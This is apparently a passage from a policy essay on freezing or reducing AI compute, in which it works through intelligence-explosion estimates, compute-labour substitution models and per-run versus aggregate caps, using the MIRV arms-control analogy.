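A freeze lets developers keep the compute they have but stops them from adding more. After two years, a developer that would otherwise have kept pace with the industry would have less than a tenth of the capacity it had expected. It would still have every chip it started with, including enough to run the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe.

A reduction takes away chips already in use, so it restrains research at once. How long the effect lasts depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient. START I cut the number of warheads attributed to American forces by 43 per cent. If governments cut chips by the same share, and algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, developers could make up the loss in about six months. They would need about four years to make up for a cut of 99 per cent. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly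 under a cap, so both recoveries would take longer than this.

The cap's effect also depends on whether it applies to countries or to individual companies. Under a national cap, a company can still expand by buying chips from other owners in the country or by merging with a rival. The leading developer could therefore reach several times its present capacity even under a national freeze. A limit on each company prevents this, provided inspectors can find out who controls each data centre.

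### Accelerating research on a fixed stock of chips

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving software, designing better chips, and helping to manufacture more of them. A freeze measured in H100-equivalents would block the two hardware routes, since a developer could not add better chips without giving up old ones. It would also stop companies from spending their growing revenue on more computing, though they could still spend it on data and staff. The software route would stay open, because a software intelligence explosion by definition needs no added hardware.

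Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that such an explosion is plausible once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The usual objection is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether AI researchers could overcome this depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

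Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the returns are 2. Doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips do research four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes half as long. If the returns are 0.5, doubling the research makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. Progress speeds up when the returns are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1.

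In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that Eth and Davidson's estimates run from 1 to 4 and compares them with other published figures, whose central values range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The uncertainty is wide enough that one estimate for computer vision, with a central value of 1.26 and a range from 0.73 to 2.09, does not show whether progress would speed up or fade.

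Chan and colleagues work out how fast an explosion could go, using averages from a study of three areas of AI research. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. On their figures, each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After those nine doublings, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today. This calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that developers never run short of compute or data.

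A freeze would make that assumption much less reliable, because the historical estimates come from years of rapidly growing compute. Chan and colleagues accept that the returns would be lower if compute were fixed. However, most estimates leave out post-training improvements, so the true returns could be higher than estimated.

Eth and Davidson considered two practical obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the compute that experiments need, and thought developers might get round both. For example, better algorithms shorten training and reduce the compute needed for each experiment. That answer fails if researchers have to test ideas in runs nearly as large as those used to train their biggest models. Chan and colleagues point out that a gain in efficiency improves the experiments and the final run in the same proportion. The developer would use the gain to train a better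 model, and would then need better experiments to improve on that model.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Economists describe this problem with a production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight a sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and substitution gets harder as r falls.

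Take a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1. The formula becomes:

Y = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L)

One unit of labour gives an output of 1. A million units give almost 2, and no amount gives more than 2. The table compares these outputs with those for two other values of r.

| Research labour (L) | Output at r = −1 | Output at r = −0.12 | Output at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.3 | 30 |
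| 1,000 | 1.998 | 16 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | About 325 | No limit |

Research output has a ceiling whenever r is below zero, but the ceiling can be very high. At r = −0.12, output could grow more than 300-fold before the shortage of compute stopped it. The ceiling also depends on a, the weight on compute. With r = −1 and a = 0.1, the ceiling would be 10-fold instead of 2-fold.

Under the same function, how much more a reduction would do than a freeze depends on r. If governments halve K, the ceiling on research at r = −1 falls from 2 to 1, so even unlimited labour could only return research to its starting level. At r = 0.5, developers could make up for the lost compute with about 1.7 times as much labour.

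Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each they estimated staff numbers, pay, the price of computing and the amount used for research. If a company shifts strongly towards compute when compute becomes cheap relative to staff, the two are good substitutes. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution:

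σ = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Labour can replace compute without limit when σ is above 1. When it is below 1, there is a ceiling.

The basic model gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily substitute for compute. A second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so it measured compute by the number of such experiments a company can run rather than by total FLOP. This model gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

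The models give different results because computing became much cheaper relative to staff, while the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than pay. Companies used far more computing, and full-size experiments cost more because the companies' largest AI models grew so fast.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which was a third of its training compute, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second model, because it assumes that the number of full-size experiments stays constant. If the basic model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result, but it changed it completely. Calculating compute prices another way also lowers the basic estimate from above 1 to 0.89, which is the case in the table's middle column.

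Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The findings give a weak reason to think that r is below zero and that a fixed stock of compute would eventually hold research back. But an elasticity close to zero is hard to believe. AI companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year, which would have been largely wasteful if extra researchers achieved nothing without more full-size experiments. The techniques in Barnett's study also show how much researchers have done with small runs. A value of r slightly below zero would fit this evidence, but the ceiling on research progress might then be too high to protect anyone.

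### Estimates of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from another direction. They ask whether a more capable AI system speeds up research enough to produce a still larger improvement in the next one, with compute and human staff held fixed. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1:

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

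They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from the relation between models' scores and training compute. The second number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

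The best available figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The fourfold figure is the staff's estimate and is probably too high, in which case the true value is below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If productivity rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the gain came over the last eight, each of those last points raised productivity by about 16 per cent, just above the threshold.

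The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate for the full training process, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the existing gains are enough to reach it. The threshold rises to about 18 per cent if the improvement is 2.5-fold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

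An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two necessary steps, where AI improves only one. If each step uses half the compute and AI cuts one step's use to almost zero, total compute falls by nearly half, and further progress on that step saves almost nothing.

Tadepalli's model separates growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do from growth in how much research it can do per unit of compute. Most earlier work combined the two. If AI only gains new tasks, developers have to spread the same chips over more work. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

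He estimates the first from the length of task that AI systems can complete, and the second largely from the decline in compute they need to reach a given test score. The gain in tasks is 3.45 times the required rate, but the gain in efficiency is only 1.07 times, too small a margin to tell whether it is fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, which he says is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did.

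Tadepalli identifies efficiency as the likely obstacle, which matters for a freeze. A developer that can buy chips can run more AI researchers without making its software more efficient, but under a freeze it has to rely on efficiency gains. He counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. An aggregate cap would make those shortages worse, so 49 per cent is probably too high a share under one.

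These papers don't independently confirm one another, because Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the Chan et al. paper and most of the studies rely on the same few estimates of algorithmic progress. The papers support the conclusion that a freeze would probably slow AI research compared with continued growth in chips, but nobody can say with confidence that it would prevent a software intelligence explosion.

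### Better software and MIRVs

The launcher freeze of 1972 left both superpowers free to put more warheads on each missile, and gave them more reason to do so. A freeze on chips would likewise leave developers free to get more from each chip. AI companies that could not buy more chips would have more reason to improve their software, and could fund that work with the money they would have spent on chips.

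Software could improve much faster than MIRVs spread. After the freeze, the number of American strategic warheads took 18 years to nearly double, and engineers had to refit the missiles one at a time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles in under eight months, and a company can copy a new algorithm to all its chips as soon as it is ready. The weight a missile can lift also limits how many warheads it can carry, but nobody knows how far software can improve on a given chip. A better AI system may also help to design its successor, whereas adding warheads to a missile did not help engineers design the next one.

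Negotiators eventually dealt with MIRVs by counting warheads, but an AI agreement has no obvious equivalent. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better software, and governments have not agreed on a unit of AI capability to count instead. Testers can measure what a finished model does, but a developer can keep a new algorithm secret until putting it to use.

### Using both caps together

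A per-run cap limits the largest model, and an aggregate cap limits a developer's total computing. The table shows what each cap adds, assuming that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak and do no other work.

| H100-equivalents held | Largest 90-day run without a per-run cap | Runs a year at a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 125 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,250 |

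If only total compute is capped, a developer could use all its chips for one very large run. A per-run cap alone does not limit the number of runs.

A per-run cap on its own could make research easier in one respect. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can do at nearly the size of its largest run. If a government lowers the permitted run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP but doesn't reduce the number of chips, the same amount of research computing allows 100 times as many full-size experiments. Researchers would learn nothing directly about larger models, but they could learn much faster how to improve the models they are allowed to train. To keep the number of full-size experiments from rising, the government would have to cut research computing by a factor of 100 too.

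The MIRI draft sets no ceiling on the total number of chips. Scher and colleagues would start by having inspectors determine whether chips are running existing AI systems or training new ones. AI agents that do research would count as existing systems, so the draft would permit running them, subject only to its separate ban on certain research. A low enough cap on total compute would limit the number of these agents, whatever they were working on.

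A limit on total compute would have to be very low to restrain that research. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that, once AI systems match expert researchers, a company that lost 99 per cent of its capacity could still run the equivalent of 200,000 of them. But it could serve very few customers, so for most people a strict cap would mainly make AI services scarce and expensive.

Governments could avoid some of that harm by setting separate allowances for customer use and research. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that authorities could pause particular AI research workloads in a data centre without shutting down the rest. Either approach requires inspectors to tell the uses apart, which is harder than counting chips. An agent writing software for a customer may use the same chips and the same model as an agent writing training code for the company's next model, and the company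 could describe one as the other.
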